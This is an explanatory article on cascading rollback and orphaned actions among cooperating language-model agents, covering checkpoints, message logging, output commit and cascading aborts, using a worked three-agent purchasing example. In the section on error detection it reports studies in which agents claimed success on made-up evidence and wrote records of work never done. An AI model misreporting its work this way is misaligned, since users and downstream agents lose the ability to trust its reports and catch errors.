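# Cascading rollback and orphaned actions among cooperating language-model agents

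## Checkpoints, orphan messages and the domino effect

Cascading rollback is a chain reaction in which one part of a computer system returns to an earlier saved state, forcing other parts that had used its output to go back as well. Engineers have studied it since the 1970s in distributed computing, where programs run separately and cooperate by sending each other messages. The same problem arises among language-model agents, which are programs in which a language model (a system that generates text) works through a task over many steps, uses tools such as a web search or a payment service, and hands its results to other agents.

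Suppose one agent makes a mistake and nobody notices for an hour. Undoing that agent's own work is fairly easy if someone saved a copy of its state from before the mistake. But by then other agents have read its messages and acted on them, and one may have paid a bill. An orphaned action is one that still stands after the message or result it was based on has been withdrawn. Designers handle this in four ways, which they often combine: undo everything that depended on the mistake, undo only the work that lost its support, hold actions back until earlier work has passed a check, or leave finished work alone and correct it afterwards. Most of the evidence about language-model agents comes from 2026 preprints, some by a single author, but the underlying theory is older and much better established.

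That theory began with faulty software. In *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* (2025), Randell recalls that his 1975 paper introduced the term "domino effect" and the recovery block, a way for an isolated process (a running program) to back up after an error. The 1975 paper, reprinted in a 1978 volume as *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, dealt with errors caused by design flaws, whereas earlier work had mostly considered occasional hardware faults. Much of the later literature covered only crashes. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) excludes every failure in which a process does something other than stop. An agent that misreads a price keeps running, so it is closer to Randell's case than to the survey's, but the definitions still apply.

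### The basic terms

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a process's state on storage that survives a failure. For a language-model agent, the state consists of its conversation, its files and its progress through the task. Rollback returns the agent to a checkpoint and undoes everything it did inside the system after saving it.

When several agents exchange messages, their saved copies depend on one another. The global state of a system consists of the state of every process plus the messages still in transit. Chandy and Lamport (1985), in *Distributed Snapshots*, worked out which global states make sense when the processes share no clock and cannot all record themselves at the same instant. A global state is consistent if every message recorded as received is also recorded as sent, so on each channel the sender's state must show at least as many messages sent as the receiver's state shows received.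 In their example, two processes pass a single token back and forth. If the first process is recorded while it holds the token, and the channel is recorded a moment later while the token is in transit, the combined state contains two tokens, which the system could never have produced.

If n exceeds m, some message is still in transit, but the state is consistent. After a rollback, that message can become a lost message, because the sender's state shows it as sent, the receiver has returned to a point before it arrived, and nothing will deliver it again unless a copy exists. In Strom and Yemini's patent, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, each sender stores a message until the receiver reports having written it to permanent storage, and resends it if the receiver fails before that. Velardi (1983) describes an earlier scheme by Russell in which each process keeps a history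 of the messages it has received and rereads them after it rolls back, so the sender does not have to roll back too.

If m exceeds n, the receiver has a message that the sender has no record of sending, because the sender has gone back to a point before it sent the message. This is called an orphan message. Storing a copy does not help, because the sender may do something different the second time and never produce that message again. The receiver therefore has to go back to a point before the message arrived. Strom and Yemini define an orphan message by its cause, as one that depends on a message or a stretch of computation lost in the failure.

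When a sender rolls back to before it sent a message, the receiver must therefore roll back to before it received that message, and the same rule applies to any messages the receiver has sent since. Rollback stops spreading at a recovery line, a set of checkpoints, one per agent, that together contain no orphan message. Elnozahy and colleagues use the term only for the most recent such set, which loses the least work. In the domino effect, rollbacks force one another to earlier and earlier checkpoints, in the worst case back to the start. The patent also uses the term "cascading rollbacks" for this effect.

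### An example with three agents

A researcher agent R looks for suppliers, a planner P decides what to order, and a buyer B places the order. Each agent saves copies of its state at times it chooses.

| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | R, P and B each save a checkpoint |
| 4 | R sends P a shortlist of suppliers (arrives at 5) |
| 6 | P saves |
| 8 | P asks R about one supplier (arrives at 9) |
| 10 | R saves |
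| 11 | R misreads a quotation: the error |
| 12 | R sends P the wrong price (arrives at 13) |
| 14 | P saves |
| 15 | B saves |
| 16 | P tells B to buy (arrives at 17) |
| 18 | B pays the supplier |
| 20 | Someone finds the error |

The recovery then runs as follows.

1. R returns to minute 10, its last checkpoint before the error. The wrong price, which R sent at 12, now has no sender.
2. P received that price at 13, so P must go back to before 13. Its checkpoint of minute 14 already contains the price. P returns to minute 6, which undoes both the question it sent to R at 8 and the instruction it sent to B at 16.
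3. R received the question at 9, and its checkpoint of minute 10 contains it. The question has become an orphan message, so R returns to minute 0. That undoes the shortlist it sent at 4.
4. P received the shortlist at 5, and its checkpoint of minute 6 contains it. P returns to minute 0.
5. B received the instruction to buy at 17 and returns to minute 15. It had received nothing before then, so it can stay there.
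6. The payment of minute 18 stands. No rollback reaches the supplier's bank account.

R and P lose all twenty minutes of work, although nothing was wrong with the first eleven. B loses five minutes. Chandy and Lamport's counting rule gives the same result. R has two checkpoints and P has three, and of the six possible pairs, only the one from minute 0 passes. R's checkpoint from minute 10 and P's from minute 14, for instance, fail because together they show one message sent from R to P and two received.

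For larger systems, Elnozahy and colleagues describe a procedure for finding the recovery line. Each message carries its sender's name and the number of the interval between checkpoints in which it was sent, and the receiver records the interval in which it arrived. After a failure, one process collects these records and draws a graph with an arrow from the interval in which each message was sent to the interval in which it was received, and from each interval to the next one of the same process. It then marks the interval in which the failure occurred and everything reachable from it. Whatever remains unmarked is safe, and the recovery line consists of the last safe checkpoint of each process. In the example, the marks start at R's final interval and spread to P's interval from 6 to 14, from there to R's interval from 0 to 10 and B's last interval, and finally to P's interval from 0 to 6.

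If R and P instead both save at minute 10, with everything else unchanged, each has by then sent the other one message, and both messages have arrived. No message is an orphan or in transit. When the error comes to light at minute 20, R and P return to minute 10 and go back no further, so each loses ten minutes instead of twenty. B still returns to minute 15. The payment still stands, because better-placed checkpoints can't undo an action that has already left the system.

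### Forward and backward spread

The word "cascade" covers two movements in this example that have different causes. The forward spread runs from the error to the dependents of the undone work, which are all the agents and actions that received something from it, directly or through others. Here it runs from R to P, from P to B, and on to the payment. Moving checkpoints cannot prevent this spread, because P did receive a wrong price and B did act on P's instruction. The cascading abort in databases is closely related, since cancelling one transaction cancels those that read its data. The classical theory counts every receipt as a dependence and ignores reliance, the narrower relation in which the message changed what the receiver did.

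The backward spread returns to the upstream agents and rolls them back to points before the error. In the example this begins at step 3, when P's rollback forces R to roll back again and lose the sound work of its first ten minutes. This happens only when messages run in both directions, or at least in a loop through several agents, and the checkpoints are badly placed relative to those messages. Without P's question at minute 8, the cascade ends early, with R at 10, P at 6 and B at 15. If P still asks the question but saves once between sending it and receiving the wrong price at 13, P goes back only to that checkpoint. The question still counts as sent there, so R can stay at 10.

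Netzer and Xu proved in 1995, as Elnozahy and colleagues report, that a checkpoint is useless, meaning that it can never belong to any consistent set, if and only if it lies on a Z-cycle. A zigzag path, or Z-path, is a chain of messages that starts after one checkpoint and ends before another. Each message after the first must be sent by the process that received the previous one, either in the same interval between checkpoints or in a later one. It may even be sent before the previous message arrives, as long as no checkpoint separates the two events. A Z-cycle is a Z-path that returns to the checkpoint where it started. R's checkpoint at minute 10 lies on a Z-cycle, so no later checkpoint by any agent could have made it usable. R sent the wrong price after that checkpoint, and P received it at 13. Earlier in the same interval, P had sent its question, which reached R at 9, before R's checkpoint.

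A one-way pipeline, in which R writes only to P and P only to B, therefore cannot suffer the domino effect. No chain of messages that leaves an agent returns to it, so no Z-cycle can form and no checkpoint is useless. Rollback can spread only downstream, but the pipeline still loses some sound work. An agent with widely spaced checkpoints may have to go back to a state well before the bad message arrived, and may undo good messages it had sent downstream. This excess loss can grow from stage to stage. Once a downstream agent starts to ask questions or return comments, the pipeline becomes a loop and the domino effect is possible again.

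### Three ways of placing checkpoints

Uncoordinated checkpointing lets each process save when it likes, as R, P and B did. A process can save when it has little state, and processes don't have to negotiate during normal operation. However, the domino effect can occur during recovery, some checkpoints are useless from the moment they are saved, and every process has to keep several old copies because nobody knows in advance which one the recovery line will need. Elnozahy and colleagues give an upper limit of N(N+1)/2 useful checkpoints for N processes, or six for a team of three, but this limit applies only if each failure is detected immediately. If an error can stay hidden for a while, processes have to keep older copies too. Uncoordinated checkpointing is also a poor fit for systems with frequent external output, since the whole group has to work out where the recovery line lies for each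 output.

Coordinated checkpointing makes the processes save together, so their latest copies always form a consistent set. In the simplest version, a coordinator asks every process to save. Each process stops, clears its channels, takes a tentative checkpoint and reports back. When all have reported, the coordinator declares the new set permanent and each process deletes its old copy. Stopping every process holds up their work, and Chandy and Lamport showed how to avoid it. When a process saves its state, it sends a marker down every outgoing channel before any further message. A process that receives its first marker saves before it takes in anything else from that channel. Channels deliver messages in order, so if R saves at minute 10, its marker reaches P before the wrong price does, and P's copy cannot contain the price. The resulting set may combine states that never existed at the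 same instant. Chandy and Lamport proved that this does no harm, because the system could have passed through that combination on its way from its state when recording began to its state when recording ended.

Koo and Toueg's 1987 protocol, which the survey describes, requires only those processes to save that have exchanged messages with the initiator, directly or through others, since the last checkpoint. At minute 10 in the example, that means R and P, and B can carry on undisturbed. Elnozahy and colleagues count it as an advantage of coordinated checkpointing that each process needs to keep only one permanent checkpoint, because it always restarts from the latest. One checkpoint is enough after a crash, but may not be when an error is detected late. R's error came at minute 11 and stayed hidden until minute 20. A second coordinated save at minute 19 would have replaced three sound copies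 with three that contained the error or its consequences.

Communication-induced checkpointing sits between these approaches. Each process saves on its own schedule, but every message carries a little extra information that sometimes forces the receiver to take a checkpoint before reading the message. This requires no separate coordination messages. Russell's rule from 1980, the easiest to follow, requires a process to do all its receiving before any sending between consecutive checkpoints. A process that has sent something since its last checkpoint therefore saves before it receives anything new. In the example, the rule makes P save just before it receives the wrong price at minute 13. After the error, R returns to minute 10, but P returns only to its forced checkpoint and loses about seven minutes, less than with the joint save at minute 10. Other protocols number the checkpoints and force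 a save whenever a message arrives with a higher number than the receiver's own, so that checkpoints with equal numbers are consistent with each other.

The drawback is that processes save too many checkpoints, because each one decides on local information and errs on the side of saving. Russell's rule also makes R save just before it receives P's question at minute 9, for example, and that copy plays no part in this recovery. A more drastic rule, which Elnozahy and colleagues also mention, is to save immediately after sending each message. A process that merely crashes then never goes back past a message it sent, so rollback does not spread. This rule would not have helped R, because the copy taken straight after minute 12 would have contained the misread quotation. R would still have had to go back past that copy, orphaning the wrong price.

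### Output to the outside world

An external effect is a change outside the system that rollback cannot reverse. Elnozahy and colleagues give the examples of a printer, which cannot unprint a character, and a cash machine, which cannot recover the money it has dispensed. They treat the outside world as a process that receives messages but never fails or rolls back. The usual rule therefore cannot fix a message to it that later becomes an orphan. They also quote Strom and Yemini's criterion for correct recovery, that the internal state afterwards must agree with what observers saw before the failure. The example fails this test because after the rollback no agent's state contains an order, but the supplier has the money.

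The classical safeguard is output commit, the rule that no output may be released until the state that produced it can no longer be rolled back. In Strom and Yemini's patent, every message carries a list with one entry per process, giving the latest point in that process's history on which the message depends. The receiver merges this list with its own, keeping the more recent entry for each process. A second list records how far each process has safely stored its incoming messages. After a crash, a process that behaves the same way on the same input can use the stored messages to repeat its steps. An output may be released once every entry in the second list is at least as recent as the matching entry in the first. In the patent's example, one process has a line ready to print and has stored every message it received, but the line cannot be printed yet because it depends on a message that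 another process received and has not stored.

The delay depends on the checkpointing method. Under coordinated checkpointing, the whole group has to complete a save before any output can leave, which Elnozahy and colleagues name as the method's main disadvantage. This would noticeably slow an agent team that makes payments, books things or sends mail every few minutes.

Output commit in this form protects against crashes but not against mistakes discovered late. If R, P and B had completed a joint save at minute 17, just after B received its instruction, the rule would have released the payment at minute 18 with the wrong price, because every state the payment depended on would have been recoverable. To guard against such mistakes, the payment has to wait until nobody will need to undo the work behind it, and a successful save does not guarantee that. In the example, two more minutes would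 have been enough, but nobody could have known that at minute 18.

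## Why a wrong message is harder to undo than a lost one

Output commit failed to stop the payment at minute 18 because the classical theory assumes that a failed process crashes and does nothing more, that the rest of the system notices soon, and that everything the process sent before the crash was correct. Under these assumptions, recovery needs only a stored copy of any lost message and enough saved information to return the crashed process to where it was. R's misread quotation breaks all three assumptions. R carries on working, nobody notices for nine minutes, and every stored copy of its message is as wrong as the original.

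Saving work can conflict with recovering from an error. Lowell, Chandra and Chen (2000) describe this conflict in *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery*. To hide a failure from the user, a system must save enough work to stay consistent with the output the user has already seen. To recover from a failure that has corrupted a program's state, it must also discard enough work to return to a point before the corruption, or it will fail again in the same way. In their tests, hiding plain crashes in several real applications added 0 to 12% overhead. For faults in the application itself, meeting one requirement violated the other in more than 90% of cases. Those were ordinary programs from 2000, but R's misreading resembles an application fault far more than a crash.

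### What a log can restore

Message logging is the most effective classical technique for limiting the backward spread. Elnozahy and colleagues describe a process as a series of stretches, each starting with a nondeterministic event, usually the arrival of a message, whose outcome does not follow from the process's earlier state. Between such events, the same starting point always leads to the same result. If the system records every nondeterministic event in order, a process can return to a checkpoint, replay the record and reach exactly the state it had before, even though nobody saved that state.

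The record of an event has to survive the failure. Pessimistic logging makes a process wait until the record is in safe storage before anyone else can see the event's effects. Optimistic logging writes the record in the background, which is faster, but a crash before the write finishes loses the record, and messages that depended on the event become orphans. Waiting is probably better for agents, since a model call usually takes seconds and a disk write takes milliseconds.

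A model can answer the same input in different ways, so an agent's log must contain the model's outputs as well as the messages the agent receives. *LogAct* (2026) makes this point against the older practice of logging only inputs and recomputing the rest. *AgentRewind* (2026), a system for returning agents to earlier states, logs every model response and tool result, and gives a restored agent those stored answers instead of calling the model or running the tool again. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample*, built a similar replay for teams of agents. It compares each request with the recorded one, returns the recorded result if the two match and stops if they differ. Replay is exact only if the program around the model behaves the same way when it gets the same answers, and if any outside state the agents use is back in its original condition.

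Suppose R, P and B keep such logs. R returns to its checkpoint of minute 10 and replays up to the misreading at minute 11. The wrong price is now an orphan, so P must return to a state before minute 13. With checkpoints alone, P's return to minute 6 undid its question to R and forced R back to the start. With a log, P restores the checkpoint of minute 6 and replays its recorded model outputs up to minute 13. This produces exactly the same question, so R's record of receiving it remains valid and R doesn't have to roll back further. B replays from minute 15 to just before the instruction arrived at minute 17. R loses nine minutes of work, P seven and B three, for a total of nineteen, compared with forty-five without logs.

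R's misreading is a recorded model output, so if R replays its log past minute 11, it misreads the quotation again and sends the same wrong price at minute 12. Repeating recorded outputs would have been ideal if R had crashed at minute 20, because R could have replayed everything since its checkpoint and P and B would have lost nothing. After a mistake, the replay has to stop just before the error, so someone has to know where the error is. Even then, P has to discard what it did after minute 13 and B what it did after minute 17, because the error has already spread to them.

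### What agents add to the problem

A language model generates text from its context, which consists of its instructions, messages, tool results and its own earlier text. Suppose that at minute 20 an engineer deletes the incorrect price from P's conversation and leaves the rest. P's notes from the last seven minutes are still there, and P will keep reasoning from them. They may include the conclusion that this supplier is the cheapest. Deleting those notes as well amounts to rolling P back to minute 13.

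A log cannot preserve the sound part of those seven minutes either. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that files each model response under a fingerprint of the complete request. If an edit changes the request, the fingerprint no longer matches and the system calls the model again. Once the engineer removes the price, the system must get a new answer to every later request that contained it, including requests about delivery dates or packaging. The price may not have influenced those answers, but the log records only that it was in the context, not whether P relied on it.

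Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found that agents kept the faulty state and reused it in later steps in 74 of the 95 failed multi-agent runs they examined. When an agent reacted to trouble, it typically changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the trouble. The researchers judged that restoring an agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others the fault lay in the plan, the task brief or a rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it. These figures are rough because a language model did all the labelling, with no human check of agreement.

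In the remaining four runs, several agents shared contaminated state, which a local restore does not reach. Shared state is a hidden channel, a route by which one agent influences another without sending it a message. The classical model has no hidden channels because its processes communicate only through messages, so a record of the messages is a full record of influence. Agents also share files, databases and long-term memory. Suppose R writes the wrong price into a shared spreadsheet at minute 12 and B looks it up at minute 16. Even if P had never sent B a message, B would now have the wrong price, and a graph of the messages would mark B as safe. *AgentRewind* has a related gap because it restores only the files it tracks, not what the agent wrote elsewhere.

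*Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban et al., 2027) gives an example from software. A planner divides a change to Django, a web framework, among several agents. One agent deletes an attribute from a core component, but another agent's code reads that attribute in a rarely used debugging path, a dependency the plan does not show. The second agent starts after the first has finished, as the plan requires, and both report success. The conflict appears only when the final tests fail. In the same example, two other edits collide in a shared test file, the merge silently drops part of one, and the tests pass anyway.

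Long-term memory can carry an error still further, to agents that start work after the mistake and never interact with the agent that made it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and found more research on storing and retrieving that information than on recovering from bad entries.

Repeating the work can also give a different result. If P's log had a gap between minutes 6 and 13, P would have to redo that work, and this time it might ask R about another supplier or ask nothing. R's record of the original question would become an orphan, and the backward spread would return. Even with the randomness setting at zero, only 68% of plain re-runs in Luan and colleagues' tests ended in the same failure as the original. Re-running an agent can therefore also withdraw sound messages, because the new run may never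 produce them.

### A proposal to log everything

Mraz and colleagues want the orchestrator, the program that assigns tasks to agents, to take over the record-keeping. It would record each task's state footprint, which is everything the task reads and writes in the agent's own context and files, the orchestrator's plan, and outside systems such as databases. It would also log every model output and tool response, so that a restarted task uses the recorded results up to the point of failure instead of sampling new ones. After a failure, the orchestrator would discard only the state that followed from the failed write, and tasks with unrelated footprints would continue.

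This would reveal many of the dependencies that hidden channels conceal, at least for reads and writes that pass through the orchestrator's tools. The spreadsheet entry would appear in R's footprint as a write and in B's as a read, so B would count as a dependent. It would also preserve reasoning that a crash now destroys. Mraz and colleagues describe an agent that crashes after thinking through several possible edits but before writing any of them down. Its successor has to start again or guess from leftover files what it had decided.

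The proposal is mostly a plan. Its experiments measured coordination faults in four coding tasks but did not test recovery. In the Django task, agents running in parallel in the planned order finished about 40% sooner than agents working sequentially, but broke the code. When the researchers fed the failed plan back to the planner to find the dependencies it had missed, the revised plan worked and was still 1.23 times as fast as sequential work. That supports tracking what agents read, but does not show that an orchestrator can undo what they did.

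Mraz and colleagues list several open questions. They ask what a checkpoint of an agent should contain, and whether a context can be saved partway through a piece of reasoning so that recovery need not restart the whole task. They ask how existing recovery methods can handle so much nondeterminism, and how confirmations from a code repository, a database and a payment service, each with its own guarantees, could be combined into one trustworthy commit. They also ask how much to undo when a long task goes wrong, and when a saved result is still usable given that a fresh run would have reasoned differently.

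The point of failure, up to which the log should be replayed, is also harder to find after a mistake than after a crash. A crash ends the log, but R's log continues for nine minutes after its error, and nothing in it marks the entry where the error occurred.

### How the damage grows with detection delay

Every minute before discovery gives the error more time to travel. A simple model shows how quickly. Take a team of n agents in which each sends messages at an average rate λ, each time to a team member chosen at random. One agent makes an error, and any agent that hears from an affected agent becomes affected too. When A agents are affected, they send λA messages per minute, and a share 1 − A/n of these reaches agents that are still clean. The number affected therefore grows at the rate λA(1 − A/n), as in an infection from which nobody recovers. Starting from one agent, the number after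 time t is about

A(t) = n / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−λt))

The table applies this to 20 agents that each send one message every ten minutes. The last column assumes the same number of agents and message rate, but in a one-way pipeline where each agent writes only to the next and the first agent makes the error. The error moves one agent further every ten minutes on average, so about 1 + λt agents are affected after time t, until the error reaches the last agent.

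| Minutes until discovery | Affected, random mixing | Affected, one-way pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 6 | 3 |
| 30 | 10 | 4 |
| 40 | 15 | 5 |
| 60 | 19 | 7 |

These figures are a constructed estimate, not observations of a real team. The formula also ignores random variation. The first agent has a 37% chance of sending nothing in the first ten minutes, and the average over many simulated teams would be somewhat lower than the curve. More importantly, the estimate assumes that every contact does harm. If only half of the messages change what their receivers do, the error takes an hour instead of thirty minutes to reach ten agents. Shared files and messages with several recipients would spread the error faster, but the formula ignores both.

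Early on, the affected group doubles about every seven minutes. Finding the error after 20 minutes instead of 30 spares four or five agents. Finding it after 50 minutes instead of 60 spares only one or two, because by then almost all the agents are affected. Faster detection therefore helps most when detection is already fairly fast. In the pipeline, detecting the error ten minutes sooner always spares about one agent.

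### How late agents' errors come to light

The best measurements of the delay between an error and its first visible sign come from agents working alone. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs of command-line coding agents, using seven models from about 2025. The error that caused the failure came at a median of step 7, where a step is one round of reasoning and action. The first visible sign came about ten steps later, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. In one run, an agent tried to enter a project folder at step 2, and the command failed without printing anything. The agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong place. The first error message appeared at step 23.

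Monitoring runs as they happened did not help much. Zhao and colleagues gave a second model the steps so far and asked whether the run was already past saving. Even when this monitor knew the task's requirements, it caught only 28.8% of the cases that were past saving. In 26% of failed runs, the agent also claimed success based on made-up evidence, which in a team would reach the next agent as an ordinary report. Users have the same problem outside the laboratory. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) describes a reported case in which the model wrote a fluent record of work it had never done, so neither the user nor the software running the agent received any warning.

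Wang and colleagues' multi-agent runs support the same conclusion. In the 88 runs where they could measure it, the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through, and the failed result came 67% of the run later. They date the failed result to the final output or the end of the run, so the 67% measures how long the error survived, and a careful observer could often have caught it sooner. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the end, but agents acted on the contradiction in only seven of those.

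The timing figures in both studies cover only failed runs, so they leave out errors that agents caught in time. Such errors are common. Zhao and colleagues also analysed 610 successful runs, and in 71% of them the agent had recovered from at least one error. *When to Intervene* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers errors in both successful and failed runs by agents that operated desktop programs and websites. Of 1,403 errors, the agents recovered from 725 without help, and the other 678 were still unresolved when the run ended. When the record showed an agent noticing its own error, it had usually done so within about one step. The median time from error to recovery was two steps in desktop tasks and three on the web, but some recoveries took far longer, up to 78 steps.

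Errors therefore seem to fall into two groups. About half disappear within a few steps, probably before many other agents could have heard of them, and the rest can persist for most of the run. An average delay would describe neither group well. The long-lived errors matter most for the growth estimate, which depends only on λt, the number of messages each agent sends before the error is discovered. If each of 20 agents sends a message every five steps, the ten-step delay that Zhao and colleagues measured gives λt = 2 and about six affected agents. This figure relies on an assumed message rate, because none of these studies counted how many other agents had acted on an error by the time it was discovered.

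## The case for undoing everything that depended on the error

Once someone finds an error, the most cautious response is to undo the work of every agent it reached. If an agent withdraws a result, everything built on that result must be undone too. In the running example, this means undoing everything P did after the wrong price arrived at minute 13, everything B did after the instruction to buy arrived at minute 17, and anything other agents took from either of them.

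The main attraction of this rule is that nobody has to judge whether the error mattered. Software can log that P received a price, but whether the price influenced P's plan depends on how a language model reached its answer, and only P or another language model may be able to judge that. An agent can't rely on something it never received, so if the log is complete, undoing the work of every receiver undoes the work of every agent that the error misled. It also undoes the work of agents that ignored the price, which supporters of the rule accept so that no misled agent is missed.

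The rule also ensures that every remaining step took its inputs only from other remaining steps, since any step that used an undone step's output was undone too. If someone deleted the undone steps from the history and replayed the rest, each remaining step would receive exactly what it received before, apart from timing. The team therefore ends up in a state it could have reached without the error. With a narrower rule, nobody can guarantee this without knowing which inputs made no difference.

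### Cascading aborts in databases

Database engineers worked out the rule for transactions, which are groups of reads and writes that a database either completes as a whole (a commit) or cancels as a whole (an abort). Suppose an import transaction changes a supplier's price from 40 to 4, and an order transaction reads the 4 and calculates a total. If the import then aborts, the database restores the price to 40. The order transaction has to abort too, because its total depends on the cancelled price, and so does any transaction that read the total. Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman analysed this process, called a cascading abort, in their 1987 textbook *Concurrency Control and Recovery in Database Systems*. The database aborts every transaction that read a cancelled value, without checking how the transaction used it.

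A cascade can repair the damage only while the order transaction is still open. If the order commits before the import aborts, the wrong total stays in the database, because a commit is final. The textbook calls an execution recoverable if each transaction commits only after every transaction whose data it read has committed. General-purpose databases usually go further and let transactions read only committed data, which prevents cascades.

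For agents, the rule about undoing dependents must also cover work they considered finished. An import transaction aborts because something goes wrong while it is running, but R had finished its message and moved on eight minutes before anyone noticed the misreading. By database standards, R's price was committed and P was allowed to read it. A system that undoes agents' work after a late discovery therefore has to withdraw committed results, which databases are designed never to do.

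### How a cancellation reaches the dependents

Someone also has to notify the agents that depended on the error. Jefferson introduced one way of doing this in 1985 with Time Warp, a method for running a simulation on many processes at once. Each process handles its messages in order of simulated time, without waiting for messages with earlier time stamps that may still be on their way. If one arrives, the process has run ahead on incomplete information and must roll back.

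Bush's *Active Virtual Network Management Protocol* reuses the method to predict the state of a computer network and describes its rollback in three phases. First, the process restores a state saved before the time stamp of the offending message. It then checks its stored copies of the messages it has sent and, for each one that is no longer valid, sends an anti-message, an exact copy with a single bit set to mark it as a cancellation. When an anti-message meets its original, both disappear. Finally, the process runs forward from the saved state to the time of the offending message, without sending or canceling anything, because the messages it originally sent for that period are still valid.

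If the original is still waiting in the receiver's queue, the receiver has no work to undo. If the receiver has already processed it, the receiver rolls back too and sends anti-messages of its own. In the running example, R cancels the price it sent at minute 12, P cancels the instruction it sent at minute 16, and all three agents go back to the same points as they would with a log. The payment made at minute 18 has no anti-message, because the supplier's bank has no way to process one.

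Each agent only has to keep copies of the messages it sent and a record of who it sent them to, so no agent needs a map of the team. The cancellation should also overtake the error, because an agent can pass on an anti-message without a model call but usually needs one before it passes on a wrong price. However, anti-messages only go to agents that were sent the original messages. If R also wrote the price into a shared spreadsheet, there is no list of the agents that read it there, so they can't be notified this way.

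A different method is to find the whole group first and then roll it back together. *A cooperative partial snapshot algorithm for checkpoint-rollback recovery* (Nakamura, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes such a procedure, taken from earlier work by Moriya and Araragi. Each node keeps a list of the nodes it has exchanged messages with. The node that starts the rollback, the initiator, sends a marker to every node on its list. When a node receives its first marker, it forwards the marker to every node on its own list and sends that list to the initiator. The group is complete once the initiator has received a list from every other node named in any of the lists. The group's members then restore their latest checkpoints, put back the messages that were in transit at the time, and resume work.

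If R starts the procedure, R's list contains only P. P's report lists R and B, so R waits for B. B's report lists only P, which has already reported, so the group is complete with three members. Any node can start a rollback at any time without knowing the layout of the system, which suits teams whose members come and go. The procedure does not handle several groups rolling back at once, though, so two errors found at the same time could be a problem. It also returns each node to its latest checkpoint, the only one the node keeps. If the error is discovered late, that checkpoint may already contain it.

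The group also includes agents that are not dependents, because the lists include senders as well as receivers. Suppose a logistics agent L sent P a delivery forecast at minute 12 and never received anything from anyone. The error cannot have reached L, but L is on P's list and has to roll back, because otherwise the forecast could become a lost message. The next table adds L and a fifth agent M, which has exchanged no messages with the others.

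| Who goes back | What the system has to record | Agents affected |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, to a time before the error | Joint checkpoints | R, P, B, L, M |
| Everyone linked by messages in either direction | Each agent's contacts | R, P, B, L |
| The source of the error and its dependents | Every message, with sender and receiver | R, P, B |

A wider rollback needs fewer records and is less affected by gaps in them. If M had read the wrong price in a shared file that no log covers, only the rule in the top row would roll M back. Undoing all dependents is therefore guaranteed to reach every affected agent only if the log of who received what is complete.

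### Khan's rule for agents that share data

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, brings the cascading abort to language-model agents. The paper is a June preprint by a single independent researcher, and it contains the most exact statement of the rule for such agents. In Khan's model, agents communicate through cells in a shared store. An operation reads some cells, spends seconds or minutes generating text, and then writes its results and commits. The record of each operation includes a flag showing whether it has since aborted and a set of predecessors, the operations whose committed writes it observed. A history contains a "causal cascade" if there are two operations j and p such that

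j has not aborted, p is a predecessor of j, and p has aborted.

If R's price is p and P's plan is j, the plan is a causal cascade from when R's operation aborts until P's operation aborts. This nearly matches the definition of an orphaned action, except that Khan counts every read as a basis for what followed, even if the reader didn't use the value.

An operation's predecessor set contains every operation it depends on, directly or indirectly. When an operation reads a value, the runtime (the software that executes the agents' operations) adds the operation that wrote the value, and all of that operation's predecessors, to the reader's predecessor set. If a, b, c and d form a chain in which each reads from the one before, the set for d contains a, b and c. Khan calls this a causal closure. It lets the runtime abort all of a's dependents in a single pass, because each one's set contains a.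 Without the closure, d's set would contain only c, and the runtime would have to abort b, then look for readers of b, then readers of c, and so on until it found no more.

A single pass also aborts every operation that depended on a. Suppose some operation x survived with an aborted predecessor b. Because the sets are closed, x's set would contain everything in b's set, including a. But the pass aborted every operation whose set contained a, so x cannot have survived. Keeping these sets takes storage. In an unbroken chain of n operations, they hold n(n − 1)/2 entries in total, or about half a million for a thousand operations, which is still small compared with the text that a thousand model calls produce.

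The runtime also checks two conditions before it lets an operation commit. Every cell the operation read must still hold the value it read, and every predecessor must have committed and not aborted since. In Khan's example, a flight-booking agent reads a travel date of 14 June, the user moves the trip to 21 June while the agent is drafting the reservation, and the agent books the old date. The check on cells would stop that commit. The check on predecessors stops a dependent from committing if an operation it relied on is withdrawn while it is still working. If someone had caught R's misreading at minute 15, P's instruction could not have committed at minute 16, and B would never have received it. But the misreading was discovered at minute 20, after P and B had committed, so the cascade has to abort them.

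These records omit two kinds of influence, the first of which is the agent's own conversation. Khan's predecessor sets grow only when an operation reads a cell, but P's conversation still contains the wrong price when P starts its next task. If that task reads only cells about packaging, its predecessor set will not include R's operation, and the cascade will not undo the task. A designer could fix this by treating the conversation as a cell that every operation reads and writes. Everything P did after minute 13 would then count as dependent, as it does when P returns to a checkpoint.

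Khan states that aborting an operation does not retract an email it has sent or a payment it has made, and concludes that dependents must abort before they act on the outside world. The definition of a causal cascade does not distinguish between aborting an action and reversing its external effects. Once the runtime marks B's purchase as aborted, the history is free of cascades, although the supplier still has the money.

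### Finding cascades in ordinary logs

Many logs record what agents read and wrote, but not where each value came from or which operations later aborted. Khan provides a detector for these logs that works from the values alone. It flags an operation that read a value from a cell if no other committed write had put that value there by the time of the read. When R's withdrawn write disappears from the log, P's read of the wrong price has no source, so the detector flags it.

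The test also raises false alarms. If a user typed in a budget before the agents started and nobody logged that as a write, P's reading of the budget has no source either. Earlier drafts of the preprint defined a causal cascade by this test, and Khan replaced it because it flagged runs in which nothing had aborted. Logging every initial value as a write removes these alarms.

Khan describes the detector as sound, meaning that every genuine cascade triggers it. This claim seems slightly too strong. If another agent had earlier written the same value into the same cell, and that write still stands, the detector finds a source for P's reading and raises no alarm, even though P read R's copy. Long passages of text will rarely match like this, but an entry such as "approved" easily could. The detector also needs a log from which the withdrawn writes have been removed, because it treats any write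 still listed there as a valid source.

### What Khan proved and what ran
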